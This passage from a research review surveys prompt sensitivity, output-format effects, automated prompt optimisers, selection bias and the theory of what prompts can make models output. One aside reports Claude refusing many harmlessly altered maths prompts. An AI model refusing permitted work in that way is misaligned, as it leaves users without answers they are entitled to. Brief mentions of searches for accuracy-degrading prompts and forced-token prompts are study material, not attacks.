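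In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, the 7B model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 56.8 points across four ordinary prompts, compared with 1.3 points in Ku's experiment. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and they also scored answers differently. Ku looked for the letter the model had chosen, while Karmakar and Chatterjee read only the first character of the response, so a model that began by reasoning would often be marked wrong. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap. Reading only the first character may also have affected Karmakar and Chatterjee's finding that size didn't predict sensitivity to the prompt among ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters.

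Another small check is consistent with Ku's results. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), five paraphrases of the system prompt only modestly changed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on MATH-500.

Changing the text of the problem itself can lower accuracy much more. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) applied 13 automatic text transformations to AIME problems and tested eight models. Most of the leading models performed well, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and up to 100% on some transformations. The researchers attribute some of these failures to broken tokenisation, which also limited GPT-4o mini when it counted letters. A model that handles paraphrases well may therefore still fail when the text is hard to read.

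### Output formats with and without room for steps

The reply format can also determine whether a model has anywhere to write its steps. Software often needs replies in JSON, which stores information in named fields. If the only field is for the answer, a model without internal reasoning has to answer directly.

Fan tested several formats with GPT-4o mini on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH.

| Output | Correct (%) | Tokens written |
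|---|---|---|
| Free text with steps | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode, with no fixed fields | 51 | 436 |
| JSON with many required fields | 34 | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10 | 328 |

In a function call, the model fills in the inputs to a program. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to make a call, it usually supplied the inputs without writing any reasoning first. When the model could choose whether to make a call, it did so on only eight problems and scored 57%. The 50-point loss therefore seems to come from skipping the reasoning steps, not from having a function available. The nine-point drop in JSON mode is not statistically significant with 100 problems.

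The detailed JSON format did leave room for steps, with fields for the known values, the approach and a checked solution, and the replies were longer than in free text. To find out why accuracy still fell, Fan wrote a prompt that asked for the same information in ordinary prose. Over three runs, GPT-4o mini averaged 62.3% with a short request for steps, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with JSON. The longer instructions account for about nine points of the loss and the format for another 19. As with the labelled digits in multiplication, the selector theory doesn't explain the 19-point gap, because both prompts ask for the same content.

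Fan attributes the drop in accuracy to formatting competing with reasoning when a problem is close to the limit of what a model can do. In support of this, accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems didn't change significantly for any of the four models. GPT-4o mini also recovered 87% of the lost accuracy when it reasoned in prose first and then converted the result to JSON.

A model's accuracy in free text doesn't predict how much accuracy it will lose when it has to answer in JSON. On the hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% without JSON and 88.7% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that reached the token limit, which is a simpler explanation than competition between solving the problem and formatting the answer.

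### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. Three studies from 2026 compare the drawbacks of the two methods, and their results conflict.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The formats had a section for reasoning before the answer, but 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text ones. Correct answers became wrong most often on questions where the format changed the reply's length most. Accuracy mostly recovered when the model answered in free text and reformatted the answer in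 a second call, or when it could reason before replying.

Three newer commercial models lost no points on average when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 36 points with JSON in Fan's test. Lee and colleagues used a simpler format and a mix of easier and harder problems, so how many points the same model loses with JSON depends heavily on how much the format requires.

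A format can also improve accuracy by changing what a model writes first. On logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-text replies with a table and filled it in before working through the clues. Asking for JSON with a reasoning field led it to work through the clues in order and raised its accuracy by 8.4 points. This fits the selector theory better than Fan's result does, because here the format changed the step template.

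Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement itself is harmless under certain conditions. Suppose a model has finished reasoning and is about to write an answer of T tokens. At each position t along the correct answer, let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Blocking the other tokens divides the probability of each permitted one by Z_t, so

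P_enforced(correct) = P(correct) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Z_t is never greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall as long as the format permits that answer. For example, a model might give 60% of its probability to the correct number, 15% to a wrong number and 25% to a stray word. Blocking the word raises the probability of the correct number to 60/75, or 80%.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with open-weight models, enforcing the output format matched or beat using the same prompt without enforcement. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from adding facts about the answer, such as that it must contain exactly four letters. Their scoring favours enforcement, because it counts a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the required format. When a reply didn't follow the format, Lee and colleagues looked for the answer in other ways.

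The proof also assumes that the model has already finished reasoning. If the format also applies to the reasoning, blocking a token can change how the model reasons, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy could rise or fall. Verma tested three models on 200 GSM8K questions and found a large drop in accuracy for one of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over five runs.

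| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Verma concludes that enforcing the format is the main cause of the drop in scores, the opposite of what the other two studies found. That conclusion depends heavily on Llama's 25-point loss, since Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points and the gpt-oss-20b result is noisier.

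Lee and colleagues found an even larger exception to their average. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on mathematics when they asked for XML and 59.4 points when they enforced it. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and enforcement, so the failure is specific to one model. Enforcement may lower accuracy only slightly in most cases, but a particular combination of model and format can lose far more than the average of 1.6 points.

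## What automated prompt search finds

People wrote most of the prompts compared so far, and usually tested only a few for each task. A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes, tests and revises prompts, so it can try hundreds. It might find a better step template than the one a person thought of. It might also find a prompt that scores well for other reasons, for example because it includes a fact about the task or a rule about the answer format, or by luck.

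### One optimiser, step by step

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, built a simple optimiser based on an earlier one called PE2. For each dataset it starts with a plain prompt and 100, 200 or 300 questions with known answers. Half of these are for training and half for validation. With 100 questions, it works like this:

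1. GPT-4o mini answers the 50 training questions using the current prompt.
2. The program collects the questions it got wrong.
3. The program shows GPT-4o mini the prompt and these failures, and asks it to analyse the mistakes and write revised prompts.
4. GPT-4o mini answers the 50 validation questions with each revised prompt, and the program keeps the best.
5. After at most three rounds, the researchers test the winner on 200 new questions.

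The revisions are based on mistakes on the training questions, so they may fit those questions too closely. The final prompt is chosen by its score on the validation questions, so that score can also be too high. Only the last 200 questions give an unbiased score.

Across six datasets, the optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% and the plain prompts 74.5%, a difference of three to six answers out of 1,200. Adding worked examples raised the average, to 78.3% when software picked the five examples most similar to each question. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best configurations on any dataset where they compared them. Only one of these significance tests compared an optimised prompt with the plain one. On that dataset, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages called BoolQ, the optimised prompt scored 89.5% and the plain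 prompt 90.0%.

The experiment provides little evidence about chains of thought. The prompts it describes were for answers without explanations, and the optimiser had to preserve the output format, so the search had almost no chance of finding a better step template.

### From gradients to "take a deep breath"

Early prompt optimisers needed access to a model's internals. AutoPrompt (2020) chose words using gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, and RLPrompt (2022) used reinforcement learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, point out that such methods don't work for a developer who can only send a model text and read its reply. APE (2022) avoids this problem. A language model writes candidate instructions, APE keeps those that give the highest accuracy, and the model paraphrases them.

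Yang and colleagues' own method, OPRO, also gives the model the scores of earlier attempts. In each round, the prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores and three example questions, and the model writes eight new instructions. The program then scores these on about 260 GSM8K training questions. The table shows how PaLM-2 Large did on the test questions with some instructions, the first two of which OPRO found.

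| Instruction | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2 |
| "Break this down." | 79.9 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4 |
| None | 34.0 |

Neither of the first two phrases specifies what to write at each step. PaLM-2 Large was a base model here, and the instruction went at the start of its answer. These phrases may therefore work like the openings "Okay" and "Alright", which bring out reasoning that a base model has already learned.

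The 80.2% is also somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues reported the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. In *Take a Step Back* (2023), the phrase no longer beat generic prompting. PaLM-2 Large scored 82.2% with "take a deep breath" and 84.4% with generic prompting. With neither, the model scored 75.8%, compared with 34.0% in the OPRO experiment, so the two set-ups must have differed a good deal.

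### How GEPA revises a prompt

OPRO shows the model how well each prompt did but not what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a model read full records of its attempts. It can optimise systems that call a language model several times with different prompts, such as one to write a search query and another to answer from the results.

GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it picks one and runs it on a small batch of training questions. It records the model's reasoning and output, the score, and any explanation from the scorer, such as a program's error message. A language model uses this record to identify which parts of the prompt helped or hurt, then rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the validation questions. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best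 average validation score.

GEPA sometimes revises a prompt other than the current best one. Suppose prompt A answers validation questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B answers only question 4, and C answers 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question, but keeps B because only B answers question 4. It then picks prompts to revise in proportion to the number of questions on which each is among the best, so it picks A three times as often as B. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised average accuracy by 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

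The table shows GEPA's test results for GPT-4.1 mini, in per cent. The last column shows the results when GPT-4.1 mini used, unchanged, the prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Optimised for GPT-4.1 mini | Optimised for Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several articles) | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench (following strict rules for the reply) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
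| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

HotpotQA and PUPA account for nearly two-thirds of the average gain in the second column. On HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search listed only its inputs and output. GEPA's version adds that an earlier search has already found some of the documents, so the new query should look for what is missing and not repeat the question. Much of this added text describes the task, which the original prompt didn't do. The ten-point gain on AIME equals three problems out of 30.

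Reading failures, as GEPA does, may matter less than its results suggest. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a simpler method that shows a model some random examples, asks it to write a prompt, and keeps the prompt with the best validation score. With GPT-4.1 mini, a single run of this method matched GEPA's average on the same six benchmarks and used 55% fewer evaluations. GEPA was six points better on HotpotQA and led on LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method did better on IFBench and PUPA. The comparison slightly favours the simpler method, because Chen replaced a weak short run on HoVer with a longer one.

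Prompt optimisers still help some newer models. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write prompts for Qwen3.5-35B. GEPA raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 55.7% to 65.3%. Scores rose by 17 points on IFBench, 16 on legal judgments and 14 on HotpotQA, but only 4 on AIME 2025 and 3 on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. Optimisation seems to help most on tasks with their own rules or conventions that the plain prompt leaves out.

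### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose 16 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%. If we test each on 16 questions, its score has a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent, the top prompt will score about 90% on average, even though it is no better than the others. With 256 questions, the top score will average about 75%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this effect. Let s be the standard deviation of the true differences between K candidate prompts, and e the standard deviation of the error in measuring each one. On new questions, the best-scoring prompt's measured gain will exceed its true gain on average by

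(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K, where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ²

κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four prompts and 1.77 for 16. If the prompts are equally good, s and h are zero and the formula gives e × κ_K, as in the example. If the prompts differ greatly in quality, h² is close to 1 and the bias is small relative to those differences, because the highest score probably belongs to a prompt that really is better.

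Most optimisers reuse the same questions in every round, which the formula doesn't cover. Hu and Tang therefore tested this kind of loop with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, and checked the final prompts on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop used 16 questions to select prompts, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600 separate ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

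The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. Only 4–39% of later rewrites were better than the prompt they would replace, so a search that accepts every apparent improvement will accept some harmful changes. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't reliably lead to better final prompts. Using more questions to choose between prompts improved the final prompts on a question-classification task but not on GSM8K.

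With 16 validation questions, the measured gain was also too high for established optimisers, by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches for instructions and worked examples together. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

Because of this bias, the scores in an optimiser's progress log can rise steadily while the prompt gets no better. The bias doesn't explain the gains in the GEPA table, which were measured on separate test questions.

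### Optimising on two questions

Testing prompts on more questions makes each score more precise, but it can also make good prompts harder to identify. Suppose one prompt has a 90% chance of solving the first of two problems and a 10% chance of solving the second, and another prompt has the reverse. The prompts differ by 80 points on each problem, but both average 50%.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, use this idea to explain why optimisation often fails in mathematics. Suppose a program compares N prompts by collecting M responses to each of K questions. The variance of the prompts' measured scores is, on average,

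(N − 1)/N × v/(KM) + V

where v is the average of p(1 − p), p is the chance that a response is correct, and V is the variance of the prompts' true accuracies. The first term is noise, and it shrinks as the total number of responses grows. The second is the signal the optimiser needs. On AIME, V falls quickly as questions are added because different problems favour different prompts. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one question usually helps with others, so more questions don't weaken the signal relative to the noise.

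Gao and colleagues trained a small model to write system prompts for Qwen3-4B, rewarding it when the prompts led to correct answers. The table shows accuracy on two later AIME exams after optimisation on AIME 2024 problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| GEPA, all 30 problems | 46.9 | 54.2 |
| Their optimiser, all 30 problems | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| Two problems, highest-ranked pair | 54.0 | 62.2 |
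| Two problems, second-ranked pair | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| One problem | 45.0–47.8 | 51.3–55.2 |

The method ranked pairs of problems by how much the prompts' true accuracies appeared to differ on them. The best prompt also helped a larger Qwen3 model. But the gain from using two problems was only about one or two points with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and on IFBench the method did best with all 64 training questions.

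These results are compatible with Hu and Tang's. Gao and colleagues collected more responses per problem when they used fewer problems, which kept the noise roughly constant, and they measured the gain on other exams. Using a single problem also raised the training score, but the improvement didn't carry over to the other exams.

### When gains carry over

The GEPA table shows that prompts can transfer between models. Prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 mini's overall score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself. But about half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA. The Qwen3 8B prompts added only 3.3 points on AIME, compared with 10.0 for GPT-4.1 mini's own, and 1.1 on LiveBench-Math, compared with 5.9. An explanation of what a search query is for should help any model, while advice on mathematics may depend more on the mistakes a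 particular model makes.

Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, also found that prompts help less when moved to another model. They ran four small models with reasoning mode on and off, and collected the questions where switching modes changed whether the answer was right. A stronger model then summarised the reasoning on those questions as short advice. With reasoning mode off, advice from a model's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but advice from another model's reasoning raised it by only 1.3. Advice from another model helped with predicting program errors and writing code, but on average it didn't help with predicting a program's input or output.

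Prompts can fail to transfer between tasks because the same edit can help one task and hurt another. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied 2,095 prompt revisions made by MIPROv2. They compared how accuracy changed after revisions with and without a given edit, weighting the revisions so that both groups had similar starting prompts. Four differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

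| Edit | Tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |
| More redundant or irrelevant detail | Sequential | −6.0 |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

Words such as "first" and "then" were associated with gains on logic and sequential tasks but losses on questions that combine several facts, though these differences are less certain. An optimiser that tests prompts on only one kind of task will not screen out edits that would hurt another. One possible explanation for the loss from requests to be brief is that they led models to skip necessary steps.

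These are correlations, and an optimiser may add reminders because a prompt is already failing. The largest effect is the least convincing because it came mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted loss was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. The models already got about 97% of the arithmetic problems right, so there was little room for edits to help. One of the findings also conflicts with a check that used word counts. Gong and Wen treat length as a stand-in for irrelevant detail, but longer prompts were associated with gains on sequential tasks.

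### Steps, facts or format rules

Optimisers correct some errors that have nothing to do with reasoning. In one of Yuan and Qian's examples, a system had to name the actor who played Marty McFly and also co-hosted an awards ceremony. It correctly identified the actor as "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key listed "Michael Andrew Fox". An instruction to give full names would raise the score on such questions without improving the reasoning.

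Format can also lower a score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that reduced accuracy on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. The selected prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins into the instructions. On AIME 2025, which the search had not used, this prompt cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number, so the model may have solved many of these problems and still received no credit.

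Other prompts contain facts drawn from the training questions. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GEPA's AIME prompt included a condition for when a point lies on a line segment of fixed length between the two axes. This could help with a similar problem, but the prompt as a whole gave no gain on AIME 2025. An optimiser described in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) wrote in its notes on AIME that subject-specific additions could help on training questions but hurt on validation questions, so it spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt.

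The prompt that did transfer in Gao and colleagues' experiment contains no such facts. It instructs the model to think aloud in plain text, skip no steps, and include doubts, dead ends and backtracking. These instructions affect how the model writes its chain of thought but don't specify what information each step should record. The gain may come from longer reasoning, more checking or a better choice of steps, and we can't distinguish these explanations from accuracy alone.

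Optimisers sometimes find procedures. On a task about when a person could have visited a place, OPRO produced an instruction to list the periods when the person's whereabouts are unknown, then rule out any when someone saw them elsewhere or the place was closed. This instruction reached 80.4% accuracy. Earlier versions of much the same procedure had scored 42%, 54% and 72% on the training questions, so naming suitable steps did not guarantee high accuracy, although each training score came from only about 50 questions.

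Of the prompts found by automated search, Faisal and colleagues' come closest to a step template. Their advice for predicting program errors is to trace the program with its actual values, check the number and types of the inputs first, and report the earliest operation that fails. Prompts of this kind raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the task from 44.7% to 56.2%. The original prompt didn't ask for steps, so simply asking the model to trace the program step by step might have produced part of this gain.

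Two further tests suggest that the content of the advice mattered. Removing the instructions on what to do, and keeping only the warnings about what to avoid, lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 points on the three tasks tested. Accuracy was also 2.9 points lower on average when the advice was written without access to the models' reasoning. Across all tasks, the advice did as well as GEPA's prompts while adding an average of 56 tokens instead of 701. However, it did not replace a long chain of thought, since the two Qwen models were 16.8 points more accurate on average with the original prompt and reasoning mode on than with the advice and reasoning mode off.

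## What is known about the shape of the prompt space

An optimiser may fail to improve a prompt because no better prompt exists or because the search missed it. What prompts can achieve and how hard good prompts are to find are therefore separate questions. Researchers study the first through proofs and experiments on which outputs a prompt can make a model produce. For the second, they score many prompts and check whether similar ones do about equally well. The prompt space in the selector theory contains only step templates, but most of this work covers prompts of every kind.

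### One transformer that can run any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that one fixed transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can compute, if it receives the right prompt. Computer scientists call such a system Turing-complete. Earlier theorems about chains of thought allowed a different transformer for each problem, but here only the prompt changes. For every computable function φ there is a finite prompt π such that

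readout(generate(π, x)) = φ(x)

for every input x on which φ is defined. Here generate(π, x) is the text the transformer writes after the prompt and an encoded version of the input, and readout extracts the answer from that text.

Memorisation can't explain the result, because there are infinitely many functions and inputs while the transformer and the prompt are both finite. The software that encodes the input and extracts the answer can't explain it either, because its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input and the answer, which is too little to compute hard functions.

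In the proof, the prompt is a program for an imaginary computer with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The computer can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. The chain of thought is a log of the instructions carried out. Suppose a program has three instructions: move right, go back one instruction if the current cell contains a 1, and halt. Starting from the first cell of 1110, the transformer writes tokens that mean "right, jump, right, jump, right, no jump, halt". The transformer uses the log to work out the next instruction and the contents of the current cell.

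The input takes the same form. Software converts it into log entries, as if a program had just written it on the first tape. Prompts, inputs and logs all use a vocabulary of 23 tokens.

This method is also efficient. If a two-tape Turing machine takes t steps, the length of the log grows in proportion to t. For machines with more than two tapes, it grows at most in proportion to t log t.

The construction separates the algorithm from the step template, whereas the selector theory treats them as a single choice. The prompt changes the algorithm, but the step template is always "log each instruction". The log never includes the full contents of the tapes, so the transformer works out the cell it needs from the logged moves, as in the earlier proofs about Turing machines.

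Like the transformers in the earlier proofs, the one Qiu and colleagues built has hand-set weights and idealised attention. It runs programs written in a single language, and the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text could follow such a program. The reasoning models given the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in their prompts still made mistakes when carrying it out.

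The proof is also little help in finding a prompt for a task whose algorithm is unknown. Given a suitable Turing machine, writing the prompt is mechanical. A two-tape machine with K states besides the halting state becomes a program of 27K + 1 instructions. But because these prompts can express any program, Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether a given prompt computes the intended function on every input.

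### Which outputs a prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) study trained models with ideas from control theory, which engineers use to steer systems such as aircraft. They place a prompt of up to k tokens before a fixed text x. The reachable set is every output y that some such prompt can make the model produce after x. The model always picks its most likely next token, so each prompt leads to a single output.

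The experiments covered outputs of one token. For each text and target token, a search program looked for a prompt that made the target the model's most likely next token. The prompts could be meaningless strings. The table shows how often the search succeeded with a prompt of at most ten tokens.

| Target token | Models | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| The true next token in a Wikipedia passage | Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B, Llama 7B | Over 97% |
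| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | The same three | At least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the most to the least likely | Falcon 7B | 46% |

The first row covers 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made even some of the least likely tokens the model's most likely next token. The figures are lower bounds because the search can miss prompts that work.

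Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a single attention layer, whose output at each position combines contributions from the fixed text and the prompt. Let D be the size of the part of the fixed text's own output that lies at right angles to the target. No prompt of k tokens can produce the target if, at any position,

D > kγ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the prompt's vectors. The prompt has to cancel D, and each extra token increases the amount it can cancel. A full model has many layers with other computations between them, so this condition doesn't identify particular words or chains of thought that are out of reach.

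### Why reaching a token is easier than inducing reasoning

A single token is easy to elicit partly because there are far more prompts than tokens. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10^48 ten-token prompts but only 65,536 possible next tokens. Longer outputs can outnumber the prompts. Each prompt leads to one output, so prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,536 of all possible 11-token texts. The 97% figure therefore can't extend to arbitrary longer texts. Short prompts may still bring out good reasoning, because most possible texts are nonsense and a question usually has many acceptable chains of thought.

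The search was also given each target in advance and could use a different prompt for every passage. In the library question, a prompt can make "65" the next token just by raising its probability, and the model doesn't have to subtract or multiply. A useful reasoning prompt has to work on many questions whose answers the user doesn't know. It also has to keep the model reasoning correctly over hundreds of tokens, each of which affects the next. Bhargava and colleagues left chains of thought to future work.

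Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the approach to properties of whole responses, such as their length or formality. Instead of searching for one successful prompt, they draw prompts at random from a chosen set and record the results. Suppose a response can fall into N categories. To have at least a 1 − δ chance of seeing every category that comes up with probability p or more, they need at least N samples and at least

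log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples. With ten categories, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that makes 104. A category that only one prompt in a million produces would probably not appear, although it would belong to the reachable set under the earlier definition. This test therefore measures what users can reach with typical prompts from the chosen set.

In one experiment, researchers asked models for stories at a given formality level between 0 and 1 and told them after each attempt how far off they were. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level within five turns from at least 90% of the conversation openings. SmolLM3-3B couldn't do this with the examples, and none of the three models could without them.

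A model that can reach every level doesn't necessarily produce the one the user asked for. Without examples, even Qwen3-14B missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random results. Control also depended on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect when asked for an even or odd number or a string of a given length. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether prompts could produce correct reasoning, which is much harder to score than formality or length.

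### Mapping prompts by similarity

How hard it is to find a good prompt depends on how accuracy varies between similar prompts. If small edits cause small changes in accuracy, a search can improve a prompt step by step. If they cause large, irregular changes, one prompt's score is a poor guide to the scores of similar prompts, and the search can get stuck on a prompt that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

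Researchers measure how similar prompts are with an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a vector. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

*Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) maps the prompts its optimiser wrote over 50 rounds on a sarcasm-recognition task. The map places each prompt by reducing its vector to two coordinates, and a bar shows the prompt's accuracy. It has one region of low accuracy and one of high accuracy. Similar prompts mostly score alike, but near the boundary between the regions a slight edit can change accuracy greatly.

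Noise could produce some of these jumps. The optimiser scored prompts on 50 training questions, and if the bars show those scores, each has a standard error of more than six percentage points for a prompt with a true accuracy of 70%. Reducing the vectors to two coordinates also discards most of the information about distance, so prompts that appear close together may differ considerably.

*Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (2024) maps 300 randomly sampled prompts on several tasks. The maps show many separate peaks with good accuracy, which suggests that a local search may find a good prompt without finding the best one. But the position of the peaks depends on the embedding, and t-SNE, which flattened the vectors for these maps, can distort distances. ChatGPT was more likely than the smaller Vicuna-13B to write prompts with good accuracy.

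### The semivariogram

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, avoided flattening the vectors. They borrowed the semivariogram from geostatistics, where it describes how quickly measurements such as ore content diverge as the distance between sites grows. For prompts, it is half the mean squared difference in accuracy between pairs at a given distance:

γ(d) = (1 / 2|P_d|) × Σ(a_i − a_j)²

P_d is the set of prompt pairs about d apart, |P_d| is its size, and a_i and a_j are the accuracies of the two prompts in a pair. A pair with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60 contributes 0.1²/2 = 0.005. If the only other pair at that distance has accuracies of 0.70 and 0.68, it contributes 0.02²/2 = 0.0002, and γ(d) is the average of the two contributions, 0.0026.

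A low value means that prompts at that distance score alike. On a smooth landscape, γ(d) starts low and rises slowly. Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a))

to their data. The constant c₀ represents measurement noise, c₁ is the variation that depends on distance, and a is the range, which is larger for smoother landscapes. Apart from the noise, the correlation between two prompts' accuracies is e^(−d/a).

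They applied this to prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1 on three tasks: turning descriptions of financial formulas into code, labelling items in financial text, and completing tasks in simulated apps.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Labelling | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

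On the labelling task, accuracy stays correlated over almost four times the distance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a rule that clears up one group of labels also helps with others. They describe the range as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated, but their formula gives a correlation of 0.37 at that distance. The correlation falls to 0.05 at three times the range.

The total variation is small on all three tasks. The fitted curves level off at values corresponding to standard deviations of about 6 points for formulas, 4 for labelling and 7 for apps. Most differences are therefore modest even in the two "rugged" landscapes, at least among the sampled prompts.

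The range didn't predict which search method would do best. Zhu and colleagues compared random rewrites guided by a summary of errors, a genetic algorithm that combines prompts, and a team of AI agents that write code to analyse the errors. The agents did best on formulas and the genetic algorithm did best on apps, although the two tasks have nearly equal ranges. The researchers attribute this to different kinds of error, but the methods scored within two points of each other on every task. On the 200 formula questions, the agents led by one point, or two questions, so chance could easily have decided the order.

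Each run tested 30 new prompts, and even the random rewrites raised accuracy from 67.5% to 85.5% on formulas and from 63.7% to 78.0% on apps. Since 30 tries were enough for gains this large, good prompts can't be extremely rare among those a capable model writes after seeing the errors.

### How the choice of prompts changes the map

The prompts in the semivariograms are a biased sample because Zhu and colleagues included only those that had been among the optimiser's two best at some point. If a small edit to a good prompt halved its accuracy, the edited prompt would normally be excluded, so the steepest drops are missing. Many of the included prompts are also revisions of one another, and their scores come from the training questions that the optimiser used to choose them. The results describe the region that a successful search passed through, which may be much smoother than the space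 around it.

Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, showed how much the sample of prompts matters by mapping two sets of prompts that asked a model to find errors in short statements. The first set contained 1,024 versions of a sentence telling the model to pay attention to certain kinds of error, one for each combination of ten kinds. A program generated the second set, 1,000 varied prompts, by repeatedly rewriting prompts and favouring versions unlike those it already had.

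In the first set, the correlation between prompts' accuracies fell smoothly as the distance between them grew. In the second, it was highest at intermediate distances rather than between the closest prompts. Some of this difference may come from comparing small edits with large ones, since distances range from 0.002 to 0.385 in the first set and from 0.102 to 1.225 in the second. Accuracy in the first set was close to 50% throughout, which left little variation to explain.

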